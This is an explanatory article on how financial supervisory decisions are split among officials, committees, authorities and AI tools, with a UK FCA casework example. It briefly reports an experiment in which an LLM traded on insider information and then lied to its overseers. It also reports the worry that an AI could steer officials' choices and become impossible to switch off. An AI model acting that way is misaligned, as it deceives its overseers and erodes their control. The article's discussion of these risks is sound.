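# Allocating financial regulatory decisions among AI, officials, committees and several authorities

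## How decisions are made in financial supervision

Financial supervision is the work public authorities do to keep banks, insurers and markets sound and honest. Depending on the country, the authority may be the central bank, a separate supervisory agency, a securities regulator, or several of these. They write general rules, but much of their work consists of decisions that bind one firm or person, such as whether a candidate may join a board or whether a bank must hold more capital. Decision authority is the legal power to make such a decision, and a statute normally gives it to a particular office or body. The holder can often delegate the decision, which means letting someone else make it, and may or may not stay responsible for the result. Decisions can also be delegated to artificial intelligence (AI) software.

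Financial supervision is divided into microprudential supervision, the day-to-day oversight of individual firms, and macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) also count consumer protection and fraud as microprudential. They argue that the two kinds of work present AI with very different problems. In microprudential work, data are plentiful, the rules mostly stay fixed while a decision is made, and mistakes usually do little harm. Macroprudential policy has to deal with financial crises, which are rare and differ in their details. According to the crisis database they cite, a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43.

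### Three decisions

In many countries, a bank must get the supervisor's consent before appointing a new director. Officials review the candidate's record, experience, conflicts of interest and available time in what supervisors call a "fit and proper" check. Most of the evidence is written, though officials may then interview the candidate. Wrongly refusing a candidate damages one person's career immediately, but the harm from a wrong approval may not be visible for years.

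Authorities set a bank's capital requirement as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Capital is, roughly, the money that shareholders have put into the bank plus the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A supervisor can demand more than the general minimum from a bank whose own risks look high. For a bank with €50 billion of risk-weighted assets, each additional percentage point means another €500 million of required capital. Authorities can also use the requirement as a macroprudential tool, raising the percentage for every bank in the country during a lending boom.

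The third decision is what to do with a failing bank. The authorities have to determine that the bank is failing and then choose whether to sell it to a competitor, transfer its healthy parts to a new bank, impose losses on shareholders and creditors, or close it. Resolution is the legal process for doing this outside ordinary insolvency, which is too slow for a firm whose depositors can withdraw their money within hours. Some rescues bypass resolution and rely on central bank loans or government money. The authorities often have only a weekend to decide, while markets are shut.

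### One official, a committee, or several authorities

One of Danielsson and Uthemann's six criteria for judging where AI suits financial policy is who would decide if there were no AI. They distinguish between a single official, a committee that must give its approval, and a fully distributed process.

A single official is one human office-holder who may decide alone under a given power. This is the quickest arrangement: an official with a complete file can approve an uncontroversial director the same afternoon. If the bank complains, it is also clear who made the decision. But the decision relies on one person's expertise, and two officials in neighbouring offices may treat the same gap in a CV differently. Written guidelines reduce this inconsistency but do not eliminate it. Few people would question one official's right to approve a director, but a bank that has to find €500 million is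 more likely to want several people's judgement behind the demand.

Committee approval means that a decision takes effect only when a defined group votes for it or does not object. The European Central Bank completes many of its supervisory decisions the second way, treating silence as consent. For a capital requirement, the main advantage is consistency, since members who see many banks can ask why one of them should hold more capital than a similar competitor. A committee can also combine the expertise of a lawyer, an economist and someone who has inspected the bank. However, committee approval takes time, and members who know the bank only from a staff paper may do little more than endorse that paper. Each member also bears less responsibility for the decision as the number of voters grows.

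In distributed decision-making, several bodies with separate mandates must agree on a decision or contribute to it. Rescuing a large bank is the standard example. The supervisor knows the bank's condition, the resolution authority can impose losses, the central bank can lend, and the finance ministry controls public money. If the bank has large foreign operations, authorities abroad also have a say.

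Decisions made jointly by several authorities can be slow, but Danielsson and Uthemann make a good case for them. They observe that authorities guard their mandates fiercely in normal times but stop doing so in the worst crises. Ministers usually take charge, and the participants share information that had been confidential or that nobody had written down. People with different training can also find a solution that no rulebook contains. Their example is Sweden in 1992, where the central bank separated good assets from bad ones and created a model that other countries could use. Joint decisions can also have more legitimacy, because only political leaders have the standing to order a rescue that requires a change in the law or a large transfer of public money. The main drawback is inconsistency, because each crisis brings together different people with different aims.

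Decisions of the same type can be allocated differently. Danielsson and Uthemann treat the failure of a small bank as mostly a matter for a single authority, and that of a large bank as a matter for several. Similarly, an authority can let an official approve directors in ordinary cases and send contested cases to a committee.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

Much of the current interest concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language. They appeal to supervisors because supervision relies on documents. *Data science in central banking* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, describes central banks as "heavy users and producers" of text. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than only answering a question. For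 instance, it might request missing documents from a bank, check them against a register and open a case.

Neither term specifies how much of a decision the software makes. At the first degree, AI searches, summarises or calculates, and a person forms a view from the results. At the second, it recommends an outcome. If the authority requires human approval, a person must accept the recommendation before it takes effect. At the third, AI decides unless a person objects, normally within a set time. At the fourth, it decides alone, and people intervene only afterwards, by hearing an appeal or changing the system. The cells below contain invented examples.

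| Degree | Approving a director | Setting a capital requirement | Rescuing a failing bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies information | Summarises the candidate's career and any past sanctions | Estimates the bank's losses in a recession | Tracks deposit outflows and lists the bank's creditors |
| Recommends | Proposes approval, refusal or an interview | Proposes one extra percentage point, with reasons | Ranks a sale, a transfer and closure by expected cost |
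| Decides unless a human objects | Approval takes effect after five days unless an official stops it | The new figure binds the bank unless the committee votes it down | The sale goes ahead on Sunday evening unless an authority vetoes it |
| Decides alone | Issues the approval or refusal | Resets the figure as new data arrive | Closes the bank and transfers its deposits |

If an overworked official never opens the file, a recommendation (second row) is held up, but a decision that takes effect unless someone objects (third row) goes through.

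Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that AI will only advise while officials decide. Because AI does well on simple, repetitive tasks and costs less than staff, authorities come to trust it with harder ones. Eventually the authority depends on a model whose internal representation of the financial system its officials cannot understand. If that model presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, the official has no real choice, and the AI has in effect made the decision. A related worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it.

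The argument relies on analogies, such as computers that land aeroplanes, rather than measurements of supervisors at work. It is strongest for decisions where officials cannot easily check a recommendation independently. An official who receives a recommendation to refuse a director can read the same CV and telephone the previous employer. Independent checking is much harder on the Sunday of a bank rescue, when the official receives a ranking of options based on thousands of exposures.

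AI can also weaken a committee without replacing any of its members. If ten members all read the same machine-written summary, the committee no longer has ten independent readings of the file. Several authorities that rely on one AI supplier lose independence in the same way. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that using a single engine across many supervisory tasks makes errors systemic rather than isolated. They advise authorities to consult several vendors on important questions and to avoid the engines that banks use.

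### How far authorities have gone

Most authorities are still in the early stages of using AI. The broadest recent figures come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance produced with partners including the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Bank for International Settlements. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 130 central banks and other financial authorities described their own use of AI. Some 48% were exploring it or making very limited use of it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling up. Only two authorities said that AI was transforming their organisation. Money and skills appear to matter a good deal, as 31% of authorities in advanced economies were scaling up, against 9% in emerging and developing ones. Participation was voluntary and authorities assessed themselves, so actual use may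 be lower.

Supervisors' use of AI is nonetheless growing quickly. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* (2026) found that about three-quarters of the 35 supervisory institutions in a smaller annual survey used AI, up from 24.2% a year earlier. The most common application was summarising, which belongs in the top row of the table.

The Cambridge figures include tasks that match or come close to two of the three running examples. Of the 110 authorities for which fit and proper checks were relevant, 17 (15%) had piloted or deployed AI for them. For work on banks' solvency and liquidity, the nearest category to setting capital, the figure was 15 of 89 (17%). Resolution, the third example, is not among the 28 uses for which the Centre gives figures. Market surveillance, where software looks for suspicious patterns in large volumes of trading data, had the highest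 share, at 31%.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance offers two explanations for the low use in licensing, which includes fit and proper checks. First, once an applicant meets the numerical minimums, the remaining criteria are mostly qualitative, so a model has little objective material from which to learn what a good application looks like. Second, a refusal may attract intense scrutiny, so the reasons for it must be clear. Both explanations are plausible, but the Centre did not test them. Its deployment figures also do not distinguish tools that summarise a candidate's file from tools that propose a decision.

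Opinions differ on how far down the table authorities should go. World Bank staff, writing in the Cambridge volume, describe a consensus among authorities in emerging and developing economies that AI should support supervisory judgement, not replace it. They write that supervisors must keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain them. The Swiss supervisor FINMA also leaves final decisions to its staff, according to a keynote by its chair, Marlene Amstad, summarised in GFTN's *The Global State of SupTech*. Yet The Star's article on the Cambridge volume, *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), highlights a recommendation that regulators adopt AI agents capable of acting without human oversight, to match the systems they supervise.

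These positions conflict less than they seem to, because only some actions are decisions that bind someone. An agent exercises decision authority when it suspends a broker, but not when it collects trading records all night without asking permission.

### Explaining, review and consequences

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, have it reviewed, and bear consequences if it was wrong. Each of these three parts raises separate problems for AI.

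An LLM can write a fluent explanation of why a candidate should not join a bank's board, but the reasons it gives may not be what produced its recommendation. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that a model's answer may come from one particular configuration of a trillion parameters, and they doubt that a supervisory AI could always show why its decision complies with the law. Human officials also rationalise after the fact, but a tribunal can question them and compare their answers with the authority's guidelines. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the separation between guidelines and individual decisions disappears with AI. AI can therefore help to supply an explanation, but the authority has to vouch for it.

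In one respect, a court or tribunal can review a decision made by AI more easily than one made by an official. If the authority has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model, an expert can rerun the case, or change one fact and see whether the answer changes, which is impossible with an official's memory of a meeting. But AI cannot be the party that defends the decision. A rejected director or a bank brings a challenge against the authority, which must justify the outcome and, if it loses, pay any compensation and decide the case again.

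AI cannot bear the consequences of its mistakes. Danielsson and Uthemann note that a human supervisor who makes a mistake can be held responsible, retrained, dismissed or, in some cases, prosecuted. An institution can lose money, powers or its leadership. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off, which may well prevent the next error, but the model has no career, money or liberty to lose. Any sanction therefore has to fall on the people who chose the system, set its limits or accepted its output, or on the authority itself.

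Perhaps only one of many supervisors makes a particular mistake, but an authority with a single AI engine may repeat it in every similar case. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that authorities may need to run several engines, but concede that this creates a new problem when the engines disagree.

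## Danielsson and Uthemann's six criteria for using AI

Jon Danielsson directs the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann is a researcher at the Bank of Canada. They released their proposal in September 2023 and revised it in June 2024. Rather than asking whether supervisors should use AI at all, Danielsson and Uthemann put six questions to each task:

1. Data: does AI have enough to learn from, or does the outcome depend on things that no dataset contains?
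2. Mutability: do the rules stay fixed, or does the authority change them in response to events?
3. Objectives: can the authority give AI clear goals and check its actions against them?
4. Authority: could one official decide, would a committee have to approve, or do several bodies decide together?
5. Responsibility: is it clear which human answers for any damage?
6. Consequences: are mistakes small, large but manageable, or catastrophic?

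They then rate the authorities' main tasks on all six.

| Task | Data | Mutability of rules | Objectives | Authority | Responsibility | Consequences of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Very low | Clear | Single | Mostly clear | Small |
| Microprudential risk management, routine forecasting | Ample | Very low | Mostly clear | Single | Clear | Moderate |
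| Criminality, terrorism | Limited | Very low | Mostly clear | Multiple | Moderate | Moderate |
| Attacks by nation states | Limited | Full | Complex | Multiple and international | Moderate | Very severe |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partial | Clear | Mostly single | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Full | Complex | Multiple | Often unclear | Severe |
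| Global systemic crises | Very rare or not available | Full | Complex and conflicting | Multiple and international | Unclear even afterwards | Very severe |

AI looks most suitable for the tasks in the top rows and least suitable for the task in the bottom row. A fraud team has thousands of past cases and works with rules that stay the same from month to month. People managing a global crisis have almost no precedents, and may be unable to establish who was responsible even years later.

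The ratings are Danielsson and Uthemann's own judgements. They do not say how to combine the ratings, so an authority cannot tell whether one bad rating rules AI out or five good ones outweigh it. This is a limited problem because tasks rated worse on one criterion are mostly rated worse on the others too. The main exception is criminality and terrorism, where several authorities share the work even though the rules are stable, the goals are mostly clear and mistakes do moderate harm.

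A bigger gap is that no task in the table has the committee-approval rating mentioned in the fourth question, so the table gives little guidance on cases where a board votes on a bank's capital requirement. The table also omits approving a director, which would probably score well on authority and mutability but badly on objectives, since most of the criteria for a good director are qualitative.

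The data problem in the lower rows goes beyond rarity. Before 2008, supervisors could have tracked which slices of repackaged American mortgages the banks were keeping, but nobody knew to collect these figures until the losses arrived. Behaviour also changes once an authority acts on a pattern, and the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers use it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of banks that failed in the 2008 crisis after reporting capital figures that showed no sign of trouble.

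Soon after the paper appeared, UCL's Department of Statistical Science (2023) responded in *Will scarce data on rare events mean that AI in finance will...* that interpretable models can perform better than AI when samples are small. This is a useful correction, because Danielsson and Uthemann mostly compare AI with people. Regulators could also use an interpretable model such as a formula with five inputs, and a bank could contest each part of it.

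### Why the number of decision-makers matters

Most of the six questions describe the problem, but the one about authority describes the institutions that happen to deal with it. It is not obvious why the number of people who make a decision today should affect how well software would make it.

Danielsson and Uthemann start with the knowledge a decision requires. The people who resolve a severe crisis draw on confidential facts and an unwritten understanding of one another. For example, a central bank governor who has negotiated with a finance minister for years can guess which demand the minister will refuse, and no training dataset contains that understanding.

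The goals also change during the talks. Everyone may agree at the start to prevent important banks from failing, but they must still decide whether foreign creditors should share the losses and whether a competitor may end up with half the country's deposits. According to Danielsson's column *Artificial intelligence and financial stability*, based on the 2023 paper, the participants do not know their practical objectives beforehand but discover them as information and interests come out during the process. A system that optimises for a fixed goal would start with the wrong one, or with one too vague to use.

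Existing law may also block the best solution. Danielsson and Uthemann cite the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts accept suspending the law when resolving a crisis requires it. Since only political leaders have the legitimacy to suspend the law or redistribute wealth on a large scale, Danielsson concludes that letting AI decide would be neither democratically acceptable nor prudent.

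Unwritten knowledge is a reason to keep experienced people in the talks, but not to exclude AI, since they could tell an AI system some of what they know. If goals shift, the group has to set them, but AI can still work out what pursuing each one would mean giving up. Legitimacy is a stronger objection because it applies however good the analysis is, but it covers only decisions that change the law or move large sums of public money. It gives little reason to keep an ordinary committee, such as one that sets a bank's capital requirement. The members are unelected experts whose power comes from a statute, and a legislature could write a statute that let software set the requirement. The case for keeping that committee therefore has to rest on the quality of its decisions.

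On quality, Danielsson and Uthemann say that a distributed process can be highly robust, and give Sweden's response to its 1992 crisis as a good example. They do not compare it with crises in which similar meetings led to poor responses, so the claim is plausible but untested.

### When advice becomes the decision

Danielsson and Uthemann expect that if an authority lets AI advise on the lower rows of the table while people decide, this boundary will fail as officials come to trust AI with harder tasks. In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), they compare the process to the Peter principle, the observation that organisations promote people until they reach a job they cannot do. The 2024 revision of the original paper adds that an optimising system may, as human advisers often do, arrange the options so that the official does not pick an inferior one. Once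 the boundary has failed, the authority may be unable to switch the system off because it performs functions that cannot stop.

Ministers have always relied on advice they could not reproduce, such as the central bank's forecast of a bank's cash needs. A second adviser with separate information protects them. Danielsson comes close to this point in his column when he asks what alternative officials have if the advice comes from "the entity doing all the monitoring and analysis". A monopoly over analysis is therefore at least as dangerous as opaque software. An authority can still refuse a recommendation if it keeps a small team that can make its own rough estimate. Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest testing AI in tabletop exercises on invented crises and requiring it to report how accurate its recommendations are likely to be.

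The prediction that AI will take over by stealth depends on cost. In *AI and financial stability*, his slides for a conference of banking supervisors, Danielsson (2025) said that a promise to always keep a human in the loop is usually not credible so long as AI delivers large savings. This makes sense for private firms, because a bank that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that does not. A supervisor has no such competitor, and a statute can require it to keep a named decision-maker. Tight budgets and faster-moving banks still give supervisors a reason to hand decisions to AI, but a weaker one.

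Adoption so far has been slow rather than stealthy. Between December 2025 and March 2026, S&P Global, which sells data and analysis to the financial industry, interviewed senior officials at six supervisory authorities and one international institution. It found data constraints, talent shortages and institutional bottlenecks. The prediction could still be right, because dependence would begin with summaries and case preparation, where use is already growing. Much would then depend on how carefully officials check this material.

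### One engine across many cases

Danielsson and Uthemann object to relying on a single AI engine because its mistakes would affect every application. It might, for example, wrongly treat a gap in a candidate's employment as a sign of dishonesty. The problem extends beyond the authority if banks buy the same engine. An engine's model of the financial system is incomplete, and if an omission leads a bank's engine to recommend something harmful, the supervisor's copy may miss the problem. Shared engines also encourage everyone to react to a shock in the same way, which makes booms and crashes larger.

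On the other hand, a uniform mistake is easier to repair once somebody finds it. The authority can correct the software and rerun every affected application, whereas the scattered errors of 50 officials may never be found. The damage therefore depends on how soon anyone notices the mistake and whether the authority can undo the decision. The error about employment gaps would probably surface within months because rejected candidates complain, but directors who were wrongly approved do not. Some decisions, such as closing a bank, can rarely be reversed.

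Danielsson and Uthemann's remedy, consulting several vendors, may help less than they hoped. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they observe that competing engines often have similar training data and the same objective. Three engines that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

Their more recent advice points the other way. In a September article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), they suggest that authorities in several countries could set up a single AI engine, perhaps to monitor money laundering or global stability. Each authority would train the model on its own confidential data and share only the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. This technique, federated learning, would avoid the legal barriers to sharing data. A shared engine would also give every participating authority the same blind spots,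 a drawback that the article does not discuss.

### Appealing against a model

A firm that challenges a decision today can argue that a guideline is unlawful or that the official misapplied a lawful one. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI removes the separation between guideline and decision. If they are right, the firm loses the second argument. When an authority trains a model on ten years of past decisions, the working rule exists only as numbers inside the model, so a tribunal has no text to compare the model's decision with.

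The argument describes that kind of system well. It fits less well with an LLM that receives written guidelines with each file, because the authority can publish the guidelines and a tribunal can check whether the outcome is consistent with them. Authorities can therefore avoid the worst of the problem by designing the system this way, but they cannot be sure that the guidelines produced the outcome. In his slides, Danielsson describes models' after-the-fact explanations as partial and often incorrect. He also thinks it is probably impossible to establish why a model made a decision years earlier, which is a serious problem when appeals are slow.

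Danielsson concludes from this that authorities should stop demanding explainable AI, because they are asking for the impossible. The advice makes most sense for the models that banks use, and *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* presents it alongside the argument that authorities cannot slow the private sector's move to autonomous systems. A bank can reasonably use a forecasting tool that it cannot explain if the forecasts are good. But a supervisor that refuses to approve a director owes that person reasons, so applying the advice to an authority's own decisions would make the appeal problem worse.

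A reviewer could ignore the model's reasoning and decide the case from scratch. An official might need a day or two to do this in a case about a director, but if a bank has already closed, a new decision would come too late to save the business, so the original reasons matter more.

### From deliberation to speed

In an early version of the 2023 paper, Danielsson and Uthemann concluded that humans benefit from "distributed decision making processes that help better solutions emerge". Danielsson's column went further, describing this way of coping with unclear goals as "not available to AI". Two years later, however, the Systemic Risk Centre article warned that most crisis facilities depend on human decisions "and even committee meetings" and are likely to be too slow.

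The change was gradual. Danielsson and Uthemann's *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (July 2024) already recommended standing facilities that lend automatically. By May 2025 they had concluded that requiring a human decision in a fast crisis "may even be counterproductive". If banks' AI systems expect the central bank to respond too slowly, they have a reason to withdraw money before everyone else does.

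*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* contains a mathematical model of how AI could make such runs more likely. Each investor either runs, by selling or withdrawing money, or stays. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run exceeds the system's resilience, θ. Staying always costs *c* and pays *b* only if there is no crisis, while running yields zero. An investor at the tipping point treats every share of investors running as equally likely, and so puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ. Staying is then worth *b*θ − *c*, which equals the zero from running when θ is *c*/*b*. Investors therefore run whenever resilience is below that threshold.

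AI enters the model through speed. Human investors who try to run succeed only with probability *p*, because they may be too late, while AI investors always succeed. If AI investors make up a share μ of the total, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

Suppose that *c*/*b* is 0.4 and *p* is 0.5. With only human investors, a crisis occurs if the system cannot withstand withdrawals by 20% of them. The figure rises to 30% when half of the investors are AI, and to 40% when all are. Some systems that are safe with human investors are therefore vulnerable with AI investors.

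The model supports the claim that AI makes finance more fragile. It does not measure real time and has no central bank, so it cannot show how quickly an authority would need to act. Danielsson and Uthemann's forecast that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks rests on other evidence, including the 2010 Flash Crash, to which fairly simple trading algorithms contributed. Nobody has observed a run by AI systems that manage banks' cash, though it might well be as fast.

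Even if the forecast is correct, most of the earlier argument still holds, because a crisis involves several decisions with different deadlines. Lending cash to solvent banks may have to happen within minutes. Deciding who bears the losses of a failed bank can often wait until the weekend, and it still needs people with unwritten knowledge and the legitimacy to change the law. Even for the urgent decisions, a central bank committee and a finance ministry could spend a year beforehand debating when a facility should lend, against what collateral and at what price, and then let it operate without them. A fixed trigger like this does not need AI, so AI's unreliability in crises is not a reason to reject it. However, a bank that seems short of cash may turn out to be insolvent, and an automatic loan could then leave the public with losses that no politician chose.

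Besides fixed triggers, Danielsson and Uthemann proposed a "strategic AI facility" in May 2025, which is much harder to reconcile with the original position. The central bank's AI would query private firms' systems about how they would react to various interventions, simulate the results and carry out the best option, either automatically or while a human watches. Yet the same brief states that AI is least reliable when decisions matter most, and that it has no intrinsic advantage over human macroprudential supervisors. Live answers from banks' systems might supply some of the missing data, but banks would have an incentive to shade those answers in their own favour. Somebody would also have to define "best" for the facility, which the 2023 paper left to ministers. The proposal is defensible only if the AI chooses among interventions that the responsible authorities have already approved.

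### What more capable AI changes

Some of the original objections were about the AI of the time, as Danielsson and Uthemann partly acknowledged. They expected that a future type of AI, able to understand how people think, would be "invaluable in crisis resolution" and could help with badly specified goals.

Their concern about goals drew on EURISKO, a 1980s program that won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Human admirals do not need a rule against this. Danielsson and Uthemann wondered whether ChatGPT would have objected if it had not read about the case. The leading models of late 2026 accept goals in ordinary language, infer much of what their users leave unsaid and carry out long tasks as agents, so an authority no longer has to write a precise mathematical objective to use AI for complicated work.

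AI also depends less than it used to on having large numbers of past crises to learn from. A model can read accounts of crises going back centuries and apply general principles to a new one, much as economists do. Danielsson's slides compare two estimates of how much a 25% American tariff would reduce Canada's GDP. The Bank of Canada estimated 6%. DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, built its own model in 12 seconds and estimated 4%, with a range from 1% to 8%. The example shows how fast such analysis has become, but not which estimate was better.

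Danielsson and Uthemann therefore overgeneralize when they say that neural networks, however sophisticated, cannot learn what is not in a dataset. Their statement does hold for facts that do not exist yet. As they point out, policymakers do not know how they will react to a crisis until they see the concrete circumstances. Better AI may predict a minister's choice more accurately, but its data cannot include that choice before the minister has made it.

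An AI may also disobey clear instructions. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a 2023 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn told an LLM to comply with securities law and maximise profits. The LLM traded illegally on private information it had received, then lied to its overseers. The experiment provides little evidence of how often current models would do this, but it shows why an authority needs to test a model's behaviour as well as its ability.

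Other objections do not depend on how capable AI is. A more accurate engine makes fewer mistakes, but each mistake still affects every case the engine handles. Greater ability does not give AI a mandate to spend public money. Systemic crises are so rare that a country cannot quickly check whether its AI handles them well. The same is true of its officials, few of whom have managed more than one crisis. This lack of a track record is a reason to distrust confident predictions from AI or officials.

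A rival framework treats greater capability as a source of danger. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), presented at the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers, introduced "asymmetric understanding". AI agents can work out how people reason and react, but people may be unable to do the same with the agents. This reverses the 2023 argument that AI was at a disadvantage because it could not understand the other people involved.

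Brunnermeier's practical recommendations partly overlap with Danielsson and Uthemann's. He wants central banks to adopt simpler, more robust rules and to be less deliberately vague about what they will do, which fits well with lending facilities that have published triggers. But he also wants segmented markets that preserve a human fallback, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann want direct links between the authorities' AI and that of private firms. Brunnermeier's strongest claim, that people cannot interpret an AI agent's decision rule even in principle, may prove too pessimistic. In his slides, Danielsson describes the explainability of leading models as limited but improving.

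The two frameworks could lead to different decisions about using AI to handle the failure of a small bank. Under the six criteria, AI becomes a reasonable choice once there are enough data, because the goals are clear and the damage from a mistake is moderate. Brunnermeier's concern for a fallback suggests also requiring that the authority's staff can still close the bank and pay its depositors if the AI fails.

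## The UK Financial Conduct Authority: AI in officials' casework

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and most firms need its permission before starting business. Banks and insurers also answer to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that oversees their financial soundness. Individual officials prepare most of the FCA's cases, and the FCA has begun to give some of this work to AI.

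### Tools in use and tools still planned

By 2025 the FCA was using AI in its Supervision Hub, which answers enquiries from firms and the public. Predictive software found information for staff handling enquiries, and a voice bot directed consumers to the right organisation. According to A-Team Insight, the FCA's analytics unit also used software to search websites and social media for possible scams and rank them for attention. None of these tools makes a decision that binds a firm.

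When it announced its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA said it had successfully tested generative AI for reviewing documents from firms. It would begin introducing it in authorisations, where staff handle applications, and in supervision. It was also building a new authorisation tool. The FCA said staff would remain "at the heart of decision-making", but it did not specify in the announcement whether an official must read a firm's documents or may rely on the AI's account of them.

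Plans for wholesale markets, where banks, funds and other professionals trade with one another, are less advanced. In November 2025 the FCA's market oversight division promised to use AI models to detect complex market abuse (Bulusu, 2025, *UK FCA pledges to deploy ‘responsible AI’ to fight market abuse*). In June 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said that the FCA was "exploring" agentic AI as a "first responder" that would speed up its monitoring (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). Supervisors would still apply their own judgement.

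The FCA handles a billion rows of data a day, which makes an agent attractive. If one row in a million looked suspicious, staff would have 1,000 alerts to examine daily. An agent could collect the related trades and company news for each alert, then rank the alerts by how likely they are to involve abuse. An official would decide whether to investigate. Rathi did not say whether the agent could also close alerts that no official had seen. If it closed 900 of the 1,000, officials would still make every decision to investigate, but they would never see those 900.

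EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) reported that by October the FCA was also considering AI agents to help staff review cases and find gaps in intelligence, with human specialists making the difficult judgements. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported a broader FCA plan to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes sooner. Neither report shows that an agent is already working on live cases.

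### One application from filing to decision

Suppose a small company wants to advise people on their pensions. It sends the FCA an application form, a business plan, financial forecasts and details of its owners and managers. A case officer checks these against the threshold conditions, the minimum standards in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Among other things, the company must have adequate money and staff, suitable people in charge and a suitable business model.

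AI can first affect the outcome during document review. The software might list the company's sources of capital and flag a forecast that looks too optimistic. It might also miss a clause that lets the owner demand repayment of a £100,000 loan at any time, which would make the company much weaker than it appears. A case officer who reads only the software's summary has no reason to ask about the clause, though they would probably notice it if they read the loan agreement.

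The case officer then sends questions to the company, may interview its managers, and recommends an outcome. If the answer is yes, a member of the authorisations staff with delegated power, not AI, signs off the application, and the FCA adds the company to its public register.

Refusal takes longer. One senior official or a small group of them must first approve a warning notice, which gives reasons and allows the company at least 14 days to respond. If the response does not persuade the FCA, the FCA issues a decision notice. The company then has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the FCA.

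The Tribunal can hear evidence that the FCA never considered, so the company can produce the loan agreement, or whatever document the summary misdescribed, without having to prove how the software went wrong. This makes it much easier to appeal when nobody can reconstruct the model's reasoning. The Tribunal cannot itself authorise the company. If it finds the refusal unsound, it sends the case back with directions, and the FCA decides again. Staff who reopen the file should start from the original documents, since the old summary could lead them to repeat the mistake.

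Many cases never get this far because applicants often withdraw when a case officer indicates that refusal is likely, to avoid a public dispute and the cost of lawyers. The FCA then issues no notice, and no senior official has to examine the evidence. An error in an AI summary could therefore end an application by making one case officer pessimistic. To find such errors, the FCA would have to review a sample of withdrawn applications as well as refusals.

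### Staff decisions and the Regulatory Decisions Committee

The FCA's most contentious cases go to its Regulatory Decisions Committee, a committee of the FCA's board. Apart from the chair, its members are not FCA employees. Some have experience of the industry, and the committee has its own lawyers. In a contested disciplinary case, it considers the arguments of both the enforcement staff and the firm before deciding.

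Until November 2021, the committee also made the final decision when an applicant contested a proposed refusal. To act faster, the FCA transferred these cases to senior staff, along with many decisions to restrict a firm's business or cancel its permission. The work is now divided as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | Must someone separate from the evidence-gathering take part? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve an application as requested | Authorisations staff | No |
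| Refuse an application | Senior staff | Yes |
| Cancel the permission of a firm that no longer meets the conditions | Senior staff | Yes |
| Restrict a firm's business immediately | Senior staff | Usually, with an exception |
| Fine a firm or ban an individual who contests the case | Regulatory Decisions Committee | Yes |

The last column comes from section 395 of the Act, which requires the FCA to adopt procedures under which the decision-maker took no direct part in establishing the evidence. Two or more people may also decide together if at least one of them took no direct part. For notices that restrict a firm's business, however, a sufficiently senior person who worked on the evidence may decide if the FCA considers this necessary to advance its objectives. If the FCA breaks its own procedure, its notice remains valid, but the Tribunal can take the failure into account.

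Section 395 does not cover the approval of an application as requested. This made sense when the main concern was fairness to applicants, who have no reason to complain about an approval. But a firm that should never have received permission can lose its customers' savings. If AI mainly helps the FCA approve applications faster, it will mostly influence decisions that the separation rule does not cover.

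### Whether the separation survives

The separation rule addresses the familiar risk that an official who has spent four months building a case for refusal will stop noticing evidence in the company's favour. A colleague new to the file is more likely to see it. In a hypothetical case, one AI system extracts the evidence, summarises it and drafts the recommendation, and a senior official who has never worked on the case reads the draft and signs.

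This arrangement appears to satisfy section 395. The rule concerns people, and AI is not legally a person, as the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has confirmed. The senior official took no direct part in establishing the evidence, and that is all the wording asks. (Whether a computer's output can itself be a legal decision is a separate matter, which courts in other countries have had to settle.)

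The rule becomes easier to satisfy as AI does more of the work. At present, a case officer establishes the evidence, so a second person has to take part in a refusal. If software gathered and assessed all the evidence, no official would be directly involved in establishing it, and any official could make the decision alone. The rule would then guarantee only one human reader instead of two. A tribunal might instead treat the official who runs the software as involved in establishing the evidence, but the wording does not clearly require that.

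A second official may add little if both rely on the same summary, because neither learns about the loan that the software missed. A shared summary weakens a committee in the same way. If the senior official asks the system whether the file contains anything favourable to the company, the answer comes from the same software that chose what to include in the summary. The company's response to the warning notice provides some protection, because it can point to a document that the FCA has overlooked. But the company cannot easily correct a mistaken summary of confidential intelligence that it has never seen.

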